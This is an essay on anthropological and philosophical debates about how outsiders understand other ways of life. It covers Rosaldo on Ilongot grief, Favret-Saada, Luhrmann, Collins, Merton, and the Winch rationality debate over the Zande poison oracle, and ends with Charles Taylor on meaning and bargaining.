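Renato Rosaldo and his wife Michelle, both anthropologists, lived with the Ilongots of the northern Philippines for thirty months between 1967 and 1974. In *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, Renato Rosaldo (1989) recounts asking older men why Ilongot men had traditionally taken heads. They told him that rage, born of grief, drove a man to kill, and that by throwing away his victim's head he could throw away his anger. Rosaldo wrote this down but thought it too simple to be the explanation. He suggested to an Ilongot friend that headhunting was a kind of exchange in which one death cancelled another. The friend was puzzled and told him that Ilongots did not think any such thing.

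Other reactions showed how strongly people felt. In 1974 a close friend of Michelle Rosaldo's, who had pleaded to hear an old recording of a headhunting song, snapped at her to turn it off moments after she started it.

On 11 October 1981, Michelle Zimbalist Rosaldo was walking along a cliff in the Philippines with two local women when she lost her footing and fell to her death. She was 37. She and her husband were preparing for new fieldwork among the Ifugao, according to the Royal Anthropological Institute's obituary, *Michelle Zimbalist Rosaldo*. When her husband found her body, he was enraged at her for abandoning him. He wrote that he began to take the Ilongot men at their word only after this.

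For years he had been able to report their reason. His bereavement let him partly share it, because he now knew from his own experience that grief can bring rage, though he warned that his anger and an Ilongot man's overlapped only in part. He also questioned anthropologists' habit of looking for meaning where symbols are densest, asking, "Do people always in fact describe most thickly what matters most to them?" He had mistaken the Ilongot men's one-sentence answer for a shallow one.

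However, having a similar feeling does not establish what other people feel. In *Waorani Grief and the Witch-Killer's Rage*, Robarchek and Robarchek (2005) studied rage and killing after a death among the Waorani of Ecuador. They connected this rage to the Waorani's worldview, values and ideas about the self, and rejected the view, which they attribute to Rosaldo, that such rage cannot be explained further. If the same is true of the Ilongots, an American widower and a bereaved headhunter could both be enraged, but about different things. Renato Rosaldo's loss gave him good reason to stop dismissing what the men had told him, but it could not confirm that they were right about themselves. What they said and did remains the better evidence of what they felt.

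### Getting into the conversation

In *Being affected*, Jeanne Favret-Saada (2012) describes how hard it was to get anyone to talk about witchcraft in the Bocage, a region of small hedged fields in north-western France, where she studied it between 1969 and 1972. When she asked, people said they knew nothing, or that only backward folk somewhere else believed in such things. Those who thought a neighbour had bewitched them did not discuss it just to inform someone, because a careless word might expose them to the witch and a well-chosen one might protect them. They therefore took anyone who raised the subject to be either involved or dangerous, rather than merely curious.

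According to the foreword to Favret-Saada's *The Anti-Witch* (2020), well-meaning outsiders tend to hear "exemplary narratives", which people tell about events that are over. These may be perfectly accurate, but they leave out the changing suspicions and loyalties of a case that is still going on.

People began to speak to her when they decided that she was bewitched herself. She became the client of a dewitcher, a specialist who counters a witch's attacks, and eventually tape-recorded about thirty séances. She also kept a detailed journal so that she could later analyse what she could not while it was happening to her. She came to see that accusing, consulting and keeping silent were moves in a conflict. *Strength and vulnerability*, an article about her work, describes the result as a shift from treating witchcraft as a system of beliefs to studying what people do with words.

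Favret-Saada learned this by occupying the position of a bewitched person, which affected her strongly. She distinguished this from empathy, in which an observer at a safe distance imagines what the bewitched must be feeling. In their position she had feelings of her own, which were not necessarily the same as theirs, so she shared their experience only in a limited way. Being in that position also helped her judge what effect a remark would have, and on whom.

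People in the Bocage refused to talk about witchcraft with anyone uninvolved in it, and Favret-Saada was able to join the conversation because she had become involved. We do not know how much she would have learned from the same conversation if she could have listened unaffected, so her experience does not show that only bewitched people can understand others who are bewitched.

### The magicians of London

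Taking up a practice may change what fieldworkers notice. E. E. Evans-Pritchard ran his household by an oracle while living among the Azande of central Africa. In the 1980s the American anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann went further and trained with groups that practised magic in and around London. Her book *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989) examines how educated, mostly middle-class English people come to find magic convincing.

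The magicians read books, meditated, practised visualising scenes in detail and performed rituals together, and over time they came to interpret events differently. Argument played little part in this gradual change, which Luhrmann called "interpretive drift". Suppose a group performs a ritual about water and one member's washing machine floods the kitchen later that week. A newcomer will see only a plumbing problem, but an experienced magician will also count the flood as a sign that the ritual worked. People start to see the effects of magic first and find reasons for believing in it afterwards.

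This happened to her to some degree. She did the exercises, and groups initiated her as a member. She has described waking one morning to see six druids at her window, who disappeared when she jumped out of bed. She attributed such experiences to the training and wrote that she had never believed in magic.

Luhrmann learned to judge what a magician would count as a result. She also shared some of the magicians' experiences but not the conviction that accompanied them for others, which suggests that sharing can be partial. But her case was favourable for an outsider. Most magicians had taken up magic as adults, through exercises that any newcomer could do, whereas Renato Rosaldo could not have learned headhunting that way.

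### Can talk be enough?

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that an outsider can learn to judge a practice without taking part in it. In 1972 he began studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he was still following them when they succeeded in 2015. He did no physics himself, but he claims that after enough conversation with them he could make practical judgements about the field as well as they could. He has also passed for one of them in a question-and-answer test. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a group's talk without the ability to do what the group does.

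Collins's best argument is that specialists also rely on a shared language to understand work they can't do. Each physicist on a large project practises one speciality, or perhaps two, and has to coordinate with colleagues whose work she understands only through the language they all speak. An outsider who is fluent in that language but can do none of the work is only one skill behind her. The managers of such projects also choose between techniques they have never performed. Collins accepts that the language would not exist if nobody did the work. He also accepts that talk won't teach anyone to ride a bicycle, but claims that it can teach them to understand bicycle riding.

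The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed with Collins about this for more than twenty years. Dreyfus held that understanding a skilled practice requires having the skill, because a practitioner understands through trained bodily responses that words cannot replace. On this view, someone who has only talked about tennis may say all the right things without understanding them. Collins replied that this would disqualify every coach who had not played at the highest level, and would leave people unable to understand each other, since no two have done all the same things. He pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and severely disabled from birth and had become fluent through conversation with the people who cared for her.

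Collins later decided that he had made too much of this case. Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved together with human bodies, and she had a sense of movement and of up and down. Her fluency shows that a person can do without many physical skills, but not that talk would be enough for something with no body.

The fieldworkers' experiences are less of a problem for Collins than they first appear. He grants that talk about a practice may not exist or may be closed to outsiders, and that a person may have to take part to hear it, as Favret-Saada did. The Rosaldos' conversations with the Ilongots did include the answer, but Renato Rosaldo believed it only after a death. A patient listener could probably have learned from the London magicians' talk what they counted as a sign. Talk alone probably would not have made Luhrmann see druids, but Collins does not claim it would. His claim is mainly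 about learning to judge as practitioners do, rather than sharing their experiences, and he doubts that even a fluent outsider could imagine what it is like to give birth or suffer torture.

It is also a claim about what people can do in the right circumstances, and a particular person may still fail, as Collins did when he tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors in the same way. Physics may suit his method unusually well, because physicists spend much of their time arguing aloud about what matters to them. An outsider would presumably learn less from people who, like the Ilongot men, see no need to elaborate.

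### Whether only insiders can know

By the late 1960s some scholars in the United States were arguing that outsiders could not learn these things at all, and that only Black scholars could understand Black history and Black life. The sociologist Robert K. Merton examined such claims in a 1972 article, *Insiders and Outsiders*. He distinguished the strong claim that insiders have a monopoly on certain knowledge from the weaker claim that they have easier access to it.

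Merton argued against the strong version by pointing out that everyone belongs to many groups at once. If only Black scholars can understand Black people, then by the same reasoning only Black women can understand Black women, and only young Black women can understand young Black women, so each further division leaves fewer people qualified to speak. Merton also denied that detachment gives outsiders a monopoly on understanding. He thought that insiders and outsiders each tend to notice things the others miss.

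This is a good argument against the claim that only insiders can understand a group, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that insiders can learn some things more easily. Not every group membership matters equally, and growing up Black in a segregated town surely teaches a person things about the town that are hard to learn otherwise. How much of this an outsider can learn also depends on how much she needs to. Collins, drawing on W. E. B. Du Bois, observes that Black servants had to know the world of the white families they worked for, while the families had no need to know the servants' world.

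Kirin Narayan's *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993) questions the common assumption among anthropologists that colleagues who study the society they come from have an insider's knowledge of it. Narayan grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother, moved to the United States as a teenager, and returned to India for fieldwork. She studied women's songs in Kangra, in the Himalayan foothills, where her background and education set her apart from the singers. She argued that education, class, gender or how long people have known each other may matter more at a given moment than where a researcher comes from. Similarly, Favret-Saada spoke French as well as the farmers of the Bocage did, but they told her nothing about witchcraft until they thought she was its victim.

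## Interpreting beliefs that look irrational

Fieldworkers who have learned the language and joined the conversation may still hear claims they cannot believe. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, reported that the Azande of central Africa put practically every death down to a witch. To find out who the witch was, they gave poison to a chicken and watched whether it died. An outsider can conclude that the Azande were mistaken, or that she has not yet understood what they were doing. She will stop listening too soon if she always assumes a mistake, but if she never does, she can't report real ones.

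The British philosopher Peter Winch thought that scholars studying other societies were too quick to find mistakes in people's beliefs. He set out his general view in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) and applied it to the Azande in a 1964 article, *Understanding a Primitive Society*. Philosophers and anthropologists argued about the article for years, in what became known as the rationality debate.

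### Two sets of rules

A reader who leaves a slip of paper between two pages has marked his place only if he means to start again from there. If he just wanted to get rid of the paper, he hasn't marked his place, even though the book looks the same. Winch concluded from cases like this that what a person is doing now depends on what the action commits him to later. A commitment needs a rule to distinguish keeping it from failing to keep it.

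Winch then considered what it takes to find a regularity. To say that something happens regularly is to say that the same thing has happened more than once, and what counts as the same depends on a rule, as in Wittgenstein's example of a pupil continuing a number series. In physics, that rule comes from the physicists. A sociologist has to work with two sets of rules, the ones she shares with her colleagues and the ones followed by the people she studies. Winch held that the second set settles whether two of those people did the same thing.

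Winch took an example from the Gospel of Luke. A Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, while a tax collector asks God to be merciful to him, a sinner. A sociologist counting prayers might record two, because both men are in the temple addressing God. Winch argued that whether they were doing the same kind of thing is a religious question, so the sociologist has to answer it by religious standards.

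Participants may disagree about what their own rule requires. Jesus tells the parable to people who were sure of their own righteousness, and presumably many of them would have said that the Pharisee was praying properly. A sociologist cannot settle such a disagreement by deferring to the participants, but she can still report it in their terms.

Winch accepted technical terms that participants don't use themselves, as long as using those terms properly requires understanding concepts that participants do use. Economists, for example, use the term "liquidity preference" for people's wish to hold their wealth as money rather than in a form that is harder to spend. Business people can manage without the term, but nobody can use it properly without understanding money, cost, profit and risk as people in business do. Similarly, a psychoanalyst studying neuroses in the Trobriand Islands could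 not simply apply what Freud had said about fathers in Vienna, but would first have to find out what the islanders understood by fatherhood.

The observer does not have to join the group she studies. Winch compared her with an engineer, who understands his colleagues differently from the machines they build. She needs to understand people as he understands his colleagues, but she can do this without praying or running a business herself.

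Winch disagreed with Weber about how to check an interpretation. Weber wanted statistics on what people usually do. Winch answered that statistics may suggest an interpretation is wrong, but the remedy is a better interpretation. He pointed out that someone could know how likely each Chinese word is to occur and still not understand Chinese. This is a fair point about what understanding is, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without statistics, because a plausible interpretation can be false and the participants may not notice, as in Harris's example of the calves.

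Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch persuasive about understanding individual people but thinks none of his claims about society's regularities and institutions are well established. The Azande are a good test of both kinds of claim because a man asks their oracle about his neighbour, and the whole society depends on the answers.

### The poison oracle

Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months with the Azande in the late 1920s and described their oracles in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande considered the poison oracle the highest authority in their affairs, according to *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, the Pitt Rivers Museum's catalogue entry for one of his photographs. The poison, *benge*, came from the root of a creeper and worked like strychnine. Men consulted the oracle away from home, often at the edge of the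 fields, to keep the matter secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. An operator held a fowl's beak and poured the poison in while a questioner sat nearby and spoke to the poison.

*Understanding a Primitive Society* (Mounce, 1973), a reply to Winch that borrows his title, discusses a typical Azande oracle consultation. A man suspects that Ndoruma has put bad medicine on the roof of his hut. He says that a fowl's death will mean yes, then asks the oracle whether Ndoruma is responsible. The fowl dies. He then uses a second fowl to ask whether that answer was true, and this time survival means yes. The Azande accepted an answer only if one fowl died and the other lived.

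| First fowl | Second fowl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| dies | survives | Ndoruma did it |
| survives | dies | Ndoruma did not do it |
| dies | dies | no verdict |
| survives | survives | no verdict |

If the two fowls are equally hardy, the reversed test favours neither verdict, whatever the strength of the poison. Suppose that a dose kills a fowl with probability *p*. The chance of a confirmed "yes" is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of a confirmed "no" is (1 − *p*)*p*, which is the same. Strong or weak poison will, however, produce more consultations without a verdict. The mathematician John von Neumann later proposed the same method for getting a fair result from a biased coin.

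When events contradicted the oracle's verdict, the Azande said that the *benge* was bad, the operator was unclean or sorcery had interfered. They did not conclude that oracles were useless. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) treats such "secondary elaborations" as a puzzling feature of African thought in general, because they let people keep a general belief whatever happens.

The Azande believed in witchcraft and also recognized ordinary causes. In Evans-Pritchard's best-known example, termites eat through the supports of a granary and it falls on a man resting beneath it. The Azande knew about the termites and that the granary would have fallen anyway. Witchcraft explained why it fell while that man was under it. Witchcraft also mattered more to them than the termites did, because a witch is a person and they could do something about that.

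The Azande were strict about what witchcraft could explain. It was no excuse for adultery or lying, and if a potter or hunter failed through inexperience, people blamed incompetence. In his 1937 book, Evans-Pritchard describes arguing with a boy who had hit his foot on a tree stump and blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him the boy's own carelessness was the cause. The boy agreed that the stump had grown there naturally, but said he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if he had not been bewitched. He added that cuts usually heal quickly, but his had festered.

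The sick man asked the oracle only about people he was on bad terms with. If it named one of them, that person would usually say he was sorry and had no idea he had done it, then blow some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. That settled the matter. Evans-Pritchard thought the whole system was so coherent that arguing against it was useless. He was equally clear that witches do not exist. A sorcerer could at least perform a rite meant to kill someone, even though it would not work, whereas no one could do what a witch was supposed to do.

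Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of *benge*, the Zande oracle poison, for his household and neighbours, and they ran their affairs by its verdicts. He wrote in the 1937 book that he found this as satisfactory a way of running his home as any other he knew. Tossing a fair coin may likewise be a good way to decide whether to travel this week, especially if everyone in the household accepts the result, even though a man can't use it to find out who touched his roof.

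The oracle was more than a convenience to Evans-Pritchard. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a blog discussion of Winch's article, includes his recollection of learning to apply the Azande's notions of witchcraft "as spontaneously as themselves". Late one night he saw a bright light moving behind his servants' huts, and the next morning he heard that an old man in the homestead it had been heading for was dead. The Azande told him that he had seen witchcraft on its way. He thought the light might have come from someone carrying burning grass, but he never found out. He admitted that he, too, would think of witchcraft when misfortune struck him, and that he often had to make an effort to check "this lapse into unreason".

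So Evans-Pritchard could report Zande reasons and judge new cases, and at times he shared the Zande reaction, while believing there were no witches. He could not have done this if understanding witchcraft required believing in it.

### A clan of witches

The Azande believed that witchcraft was a physical substance in the belly, which a son inherited from his father. They could look for it by opening a dead man's body. Evans-Pritchard thought they were probably finding food in the small intestine, and he saw that their beliefs led to a contradiction.

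Suppose that a man is a witch if and only if his father was one. The men of a Zande clan trace their descent from one ancestor through their fathers, so if an examination finds witchcraft substance in one man, the ancestor must have had it and passed it down to every other man in the clan. If an examination of another man finds none, the same reasoning shows that no man in the clan is a witch. The two results together would make every man in the clan both a witch and not a witch. One positive result in each clan would make all Zande men witches, and one negative result in each would mean that none were.

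Azande had ways to avoid some of this. If a man turned out to be a witch, his kinsmen could say that he was illegitimate and had inherited his witchcraft from somebody outside the clan. A man could also have the witchcraft substance without its ever becoming active. But according to Evans-Pritchard, Azande did not usually feel any need for these explanations. They could follow the argument when he put it to them, but they didn't accept the conclusion, because they had no theoretical interest in the subject.

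Winch agreed with this description but objected to calling it a failure to see a contradiction. Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch* quotes him as writing that the person who misunderstands is "the European, obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". Winch compared the case to a game in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick. Once the trick is pointed out, the players see that it was never much of a game and stop playing. Azande who heard about the contradiction did not stop consulting oracles. Winch inferred that they had not been engaged in the kind of theorizing in which a contradiction would matter.

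Evans-Pritchard's own observations support Winch here. He reported that nobody asked the oracle whether a man was a witch, only whether he was bewitching someone at the time. Any Zande might be a witch, and it made little difference whether he was. A sick man already assumed that any of his neighbours might be harming him and wanted to know which one was, so a proof that the whole clan were witches would have given him nothing to act on.

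But the Azande did not ignore inheritance altogether. They suspected the close kin of a known witch, and a family might have a dead relative's body opened to clear its name. They drew the inference from father to son where it affected someone's reputation, but did not extend it to the whole clan. This may have been sensible, but it does not prove that they had no theory. People elsewhere also use theories without working out all their implications. Most patients who take an antibiotic, for example, have never asked whether their beliefs about germs are consistent.

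### Making sense of the rites

Winch's larger objection was to the claim that Europeans are right about witches and the Azande are wrong. He argued that one needs a notion of reality independent of both science and magic to say that science agrees with reality and magic does not. Evans-Pritchard took his notion from science, so he was judging magic by the standards of a different practice. According to *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006), Winch's charge was that Evans-Pritchard had judged magic by a test suited to technology, though magic did not serve as a technology in Zande life.

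Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, defends this by looking at how people use the word "real". Asking whether a five-pound note is real means asking whether it is forged, while asking whether a leg is real means asking whether it is artificial, and people check the two in different ways. Azande also distinguished people who were really bewitched from people who only seemed to be, and they used the oracle to tell. On Sharrock's reading, Evans-Pritchard wrongly supposed that only scientists can say what "real" means.

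This does not make every belief as good as any other, as Winch himself said. Lukes quotes his warning that people who give up the idea of checking beliefs against something independent fall into "an extreme Protagorean relativism", after the Greek philosopher Protagoras, who held that things are for each person as they seem to that person. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* points out that Winch can hardly have meant that it is wrong to think oneself right. It suggests that he objected only to saying that reality itself validates one's own way of deciding what is real.

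Winch suggested instead that a Zande rite is less like a failed technique than like something familiar from our own lives, such as prayer. A Christian farmer may pray for his crops and add "if it be Thy will". If hail destroys them, he does not conclude that his method was faulty, because praying was partly a way of accepting that the harvest was not in his hands. Winch thought Zande rites might also express an attitude to misfortune, though he did not claim it was the Christian one. He saw in them a "drama of resentments, evil-doing, revenge, expiation" through which people could go on living together after something had gone wrong.

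Winch used the same method against the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had considered a report of Australian Aboriginal people carrying sticks or stones that they treated as their souls. A man who lost his stick anointed himself as people anoint the dead. MacIntyre thought the idea of carrying one's soul around made no sense. Winch asked him to imagine a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair, loses it, feels guilty and asks her to forgive him. The comparison is only a start, since few lovers think the hair is the beloved, but it suggests questions an outsider could ask, such as what a man does differently after he loses his stick.

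Comparisons like these need common ground, and Winch looked for it in what he called limiting notions. People everywhere are born, have sexual relations and die, and every society has arrangements for dealing with these facts. He took the idea partly from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who observed that all nations have some religion, solemn marriages and burials. An outsider can start by finding out how people treat their dead, without assuming that they think about death as she does. Lukes calls these closing remarks "rather dark", and Winch does not explain how an observer should get from understanding burials to understanding the Zande oracle, which involved poisoning chickens. The link is probably death, since the Azande avenged their dead and needed an oracle to identify whom to take vengeance on.

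### Why check an oracle twice?

Winch held that an oracle's verdict is not a prediction, because Azande continued to consult oracles whatever happened afterwards. Mounce accepts that this supports Winch's view but thinks that other details of the practice outweigh it. Azande had a stock of explanations for why a verdict had not come true, which they would not have needed if nobody had expected it to.

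The second fowl is a bigger problem for Winch. The man who wanted to know whether Ndoruma had tampered with his roof used it to check the oracle's first answer, as he might check the story of a witness he distrusted. Checking makes sense only if Ndoruma either did it or did not, whatever the result with the first fowl. Mounce contrasts this with a scene in Tolstoy in which Caucasian tribesmen, surrounded by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and tie themselves together with leather thongs. They know they are about to die, and the ceremony expresses their readiness to meet death together. They do not use it to find anything out, so they have nothing to check.

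Sharrock replies that the Azande did not treat an oracle's verdict as a hypothesis to be tested. He also observes that scientists explain away failed predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, Neptune, but anyone with a good telescope could then look for it. A claim that sorcery had spoiled the oracle did not usually lead to such an independent check.

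The reply about hypotheses doesn't save Winch's reading either. A nurse taking a patient's temperature isn't testing the thermometer, but she expects it to be accurate, and if it reads 20 degrees she will say it is broken. Azande seem to have used the oracle in roughly this way, as an instrument that could go wrong. If so, we can judge it by whether it was right about Ndoruma going near the roof, a standard they accepted themselves. On the simple assumptions above, it would do no better than chance, and we can say so without a theory of how science relates to reality.

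Robin Horton, a British anthropologist who worked in Nigeria for decades, went much further than Mounce. He argued in the 1960s that African religions are theories in much the same sense as scientific ones. In his view, when everyday knowledge isn't enough, people everywhere suppose that there are hidden things behind what they see, such as atoms and germs or gods and witches, and use them to explain, predict and control events. A diviner who traces an illness to a quarrel links two things that people wouldn't ordinarily connect, and Horton thought the link might sometimes be real, since distress can make people ill. He thought the main difference from science was that people in what he called closed societies knew of no alternative to their theories and found challenges to them threatening.

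Horton also considered what happened when Africans became Christians. Many founded or joined independent churches that offered healing and protection, much as the older religions had. If people had wanted only to express an attitude to misfortune, it is hard to see why healing would have mattered so much to them.

Horton's account fits the granary and the boy with the festering foot. It fits the clan of witches less well, because people interested mainly in theory would probably have wanted to resolve the contradiction. Horton rightly observed that Azande used witchcraft to explain events and oracles to get information, and Winch rightly observed that they used both to manage their resentments. These observations conflict only if a rite must have one purpose, and the man who blows out water to show his goodwill may also expect his neighbour to get better. Charles Taylor later argued that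 the Azande never separated the two purposes in the way both men supposed.

Mounce is uneasy with the claim, made by both Evans-Pritchard and Horton, that the Azande had simply made a mistake. He asks his readers to imagine being told to stick a pin in the eye of an excellent drawing of their mother. Most people would find this hard to do, and if their mother then developed an eye disease, many would feel for a moment that the two were connected. Mounce thinks "mistaken" is too mild a word for that feeling, because it suggests that a pin in a drawing might have damaged an eye but happened not to. He calls the idea absurd, and adds that people certainly can believe absurd things. His example helps an outsider more than this verdict does, because anyone who hesitates with the pin has felt a little of what she is trying to understand.

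### The reasons people give

MacIntyre had a different objection, which does not depend on the Azande. People can be wrong about why they act. Someone may have a good reason to do something, and do it, without that reason being the cause. For example, a man may open a window after a hypnotist has suggested it, and say that the room was stuffy, which may well be true. To learn whether that is why he opened it, an observer has to find out what he does in other stuffy rooms and what other people do after the same suggestion. MacIntyre concluded that social scientists need causal generalisations, which Winch had seemed to rule out.

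In 1958, Winch allowed that an observer may know someone's motives better than the person does. Suppose a man fails to post a letter containing money he owes to a colleague, and a psychoanalyst says that he unconsciously resents the colleague for having been promoted over his head. Winch accepted such explanations only if the man understands what it is to be promoted over somebody's head, because without that concept he could not resent the promotion, even unconsciously.

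Winch's test is a good way to decide which motives we can intelligibly ascribe to a person, but MacIntyre had asked how to find the motive the person acted on. In the case of the southern Indian calves, the farmers would understand both "the males are weaker" and "we have no use for males" as explanations. Both pass Winch's test, and only something like a comparison between districts could decide between them. In the preface to the 1990 edition of his book, Winch admitted that he had used the word "cause" carelessly, as a philosopher of natural science might, although people ordinarily speak of causes in many ways, including when they ask about motives. This removes the impression that he wanted to ban causal questions from the study of society. MacIntyre's objection still holds, however, so there is a limit to what an outsider can learn from the participants' own account.

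### What translation takes for granted

The philosopher Martin Hollis began a 1960s essay with the example of Yoruba people in West Africa who carried boxes covered with cowrie shells. When asked about the boxes, the people apparently said that these were their heads or souls, which they were protecting from witchcraft. Hollis wondered how anyone could know they had said this. A translator cannot check the words for "soul" and "witchcraft" by pointing, so she has to translate simpler words first and work from those.

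A translator learns the simpler words by hearing people use them when she can see what they are talking about. If someone says a sentence whenever a brown cow comes past, she may guess that it means "there is a brown cow". That guess assumes that the speaker sees the cow too, says what he believes and is generally right about cows. If she allowed that he might be seeing something else, or speaking falsely about it, she could not learn what his words meant by listening. Hollis called this stock of shared truths a bridgehead, and she needs it before she can interpret anything strange.

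A translator who thinks she has found the word for "not" expects people who accept a statement to reject it when that word is added. If they always accept both versions, she has good reason to think the word means something else. Steven Lukes argued more generally in a 1967 essay that many standards for good reasons vary from society to society, but any people with a language must distinguish truth from falsehood and have some rule against contradiction. Otherwise, he argued, an outsider could never establish that they held beliefs.

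Winch largely accepted this. According to Lukes, Winch wrote that a demand for consistency limits which forms of rationality we can grasp, but does not determine "what is to count as consistency" in a particular case. We have to learn that from how people live. In the clan case, the formal rule that a man cannot both be a witch and not be one leaves open whether a negative examination shows that he never had the substance or only that it had not grown.

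I think the two sides are closer than their heated debate suggests. Hollis and Lukes establish that an outsider and the people she studies must share many beliefs about cows, rain and who is standing where. Winch's limiting notions presuppose this too, since an observer has to recognise a birth or a corpse when she sees one. But she cannot work out what to make of the boxes from this bridgehead of shared beliefs alone.

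When a belief looks irrational, philosophers have often recommended a principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to prefer a translation that makes most of what people say true and consistent. The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made the principle famous. It is a sensible defence against bad translation. When an apparently sane person seems to say that his head is a box, the most likely explanation is that the listener has mistranslated the word for "head".

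Interpreting people too charitably hides mistakes they really make. The anthropologist and philosopher Ernest Gellner imagined a society with the concept of "bobility", a word its members apply both to people who are brave and generous and to people who hold a certain office. A charitable interpreter would remove the contradictions by saying that the word has two meanings. That would hide the most important fact about the word, that because nobody separates the two meanings, officeholders get credit for virtues they may not have. An outsider who explains away the confusion may therefore help the people who benefit from it.

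In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a better rule, the principle of humanity. An interpreter who follows it credits people with beliefs and wishes that fit together in a way she can understand, given their experience, even if some of the beliefs are false. A child would very likely come to trust *benge* after growing up among people who consulted it, hearing a good explanation whenever it failed and never meeting anyone who doubted it. Under this rule, an outsider can say that the Azande were wrong about witches without treating them as stupid, but she must also explain how they came to be wrong, as Evans-Pritchard had done.

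### Practices with open borders

In 1958 Winch had written as though science and religion each had their own standards, with little connection between them. Critics took this to mean that nobody can criticise a practice from outside it. Mounce traces the idea to a misreading of the term "language game", which some of Wittgenstein's followers applied to whole practices such as religion. Wittgenstein's own examples include giving orders and talking about pain, which happen within almost any practice. A doctor who puts a slip in a box each time a patient has a pain in his hand is engaged in one activity, but he talks about slips and pains in quite different ways. Azande likewise kept using their ordinary concepts of who did what when they put questions to the poison oracle. A critic can use those concepts without bringing in scientific standards.

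MacIntyre supported the same point with a historical example. In seventeenth-century Scotland, where courts executed people for witchcraft, some people began to ask whether witches existed. They belonged to a society that believed in witches, so no outsider was imposing a foreign standard. They had encountered more than one way of thinking and could compare them, as MacIntyre said many Africans were doing in his own day. If a practice contained all the standards by which anyone could judge it, they could not have asked their question.

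Winch conceded in the 1990 preface that he had tied meaning too closely to rules and should have been more careful in claiming that all meaningful behaviour follows them. He also regretted giving the impression that social practices are self-contained. He now stressed that practices overlap and that people carry ways of speaking from one into another. Sharrock adds that in 1997 Winch regretted using the Azande as an example, because readers thought he was writing about the difficulty of understanding other cultures. Winch had been interested in what understanding is, and believed that people within one culture may find each other just as puzzling.

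These concessions answer the charge that Winch confined every society to its own standards. They also weaken his complaint about Evans-Pritchard. If Zande practices are not closed off from others, a Zande can ask whether witches exist, and an anthropologist who answers him may be addressing the same question. Dennis and Rooke, in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, still side with Winch. They look for the point where an analyst slips in a claim that the analysis did not require, and they call it a "Winch moment".

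Often there is no need to say that witches don't exist. One can describe how Azande chose names for the oracle, for example, without saying it. But sometimes somebody has to. When Evans-Pritchard was writing, British officials governed the Azande and had to decide what to do about people accused of killing by witchcraft. He wrote that they needed to know whether witchcraft was a fact to decide this. The accused, who were Azande themselves, needed the answer even more than the officials did.

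The debate also relied heavily on one account, Evans-Pritchard's description of the Azande in the 1920s. Geschiere, rereading the 1937 book after fifty-five years, still admires it but is struck by how orderly it makes Zande ideas look. Evans-Pritchard wanted to show, against Western prejudice, that those ideas were coherent. More recent studies of witchcraft emphasise uncertainty and disorder, and describe how easily people connect such ideas with modern changes. Some disorder was already visible in the 1930s. Evans-Pritchard noted that children who grew up at mission stations and did not return to their people's social life were exceptions to his rule that nobody could be talked out of believing in witches.

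## Comparing their way of life with one's own

Winch and his critics mostly argued about whether an outsider should use the standards of the people she studies or those of her own society. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought she should rely on neither alone. In three essays he later collected in *Philosophy and the Human Sciences* (1985), he argued that an outsider understands another way of life by comparing it with her own, and that the comparison may show that either of them is confused.

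### Meaning in a field of contrasts

Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, starts from an ordinary sense of the word "meaning", as in what an event means to somebody. Meaning in this sense is for a person or a group. It is also of something, such as a gesture, that we could describe without mentioning its meaning. And it exists in a field, Taylor's term for the other meanings it contrasts with.

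When a clerk lowers his eyes and says "Certainly, sir", his manager may find him respectful, cringing, mildly mocking or insolent. If nobody in the office had ever been ironic towards a superior, the manager would have no reason to wonder whether the clerk was mocking. And in a society where nobody gave orders, people could not behave in any of these ways.

The words people have for their feelings also affect what they feel. Taylor points out that a powerful novel may show a reader an emotion she had not been aware of, and that it is hard to say afterwards whether she had felt it all along. But adopting a word for a feeling does not guarantee that she has it, and her friends may rightly tell her that she is deceiving herself. Taylor concludes that human beings are self-interpreting animals, because a person's understanding of her feelings is part of what those feelings are. Astronomers' beliefs,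 by contrast, do not affect the orbits of planets.

### One meeting, two acts

Taylor's main example is bargaining. In a society that bargains, people distinguish making an offer, negotiating in good or bad faith, breaking off talks and reaching a deal. These distinctions depend on the idea of separate parties who have their own aims and are free to walk away. Taylor contrasts this with the traditional Japanese village, where, according to the historian Thomas C. Smith, people highly valued unanimous decisions. Villagers discussed and adjusted their differences, but if two sides formed and each tried to outvote the other or force it to settle, the villagers would have considered the consensus shattered.

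Imagine farmers meeting in a dry summer to share the water from a channel. The details below are invented, but they follow Taylor's contrast.

| What a film would show | Where people bargain | Where a village decides by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| The farmers from the upper fields sit together, and one man speaks for them | A party is stating its position | A faction is forming, and the meeting is going wrong |
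| He says they could manage with water three days in five | He is making an opening offer | He is describing a need for everyone to consider |
| An old man stays silent for an hour | He is holding out for better terms | He does not yet agree, so there is no decision |
| Everybody nods and goes home | The parties have a deal | The village has made up its mind |

Taylor argues that the villagers do not bargain at all, rather than bargaining without words for it. People can live under the same heavens as physicists without having heard of Newton's mechanics, but they cannot bargain without making the distinctions that bargaining involves. He compares these distinctions to the rule for moving the queen in chess. Without such rules, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but they would not be playing chess. The philosopher John Searle calls rules like this constitutive. Chess could exist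 without some of its other rules, such as the one that a player must say "j'adoube" before touching a piece he does not intend to move.

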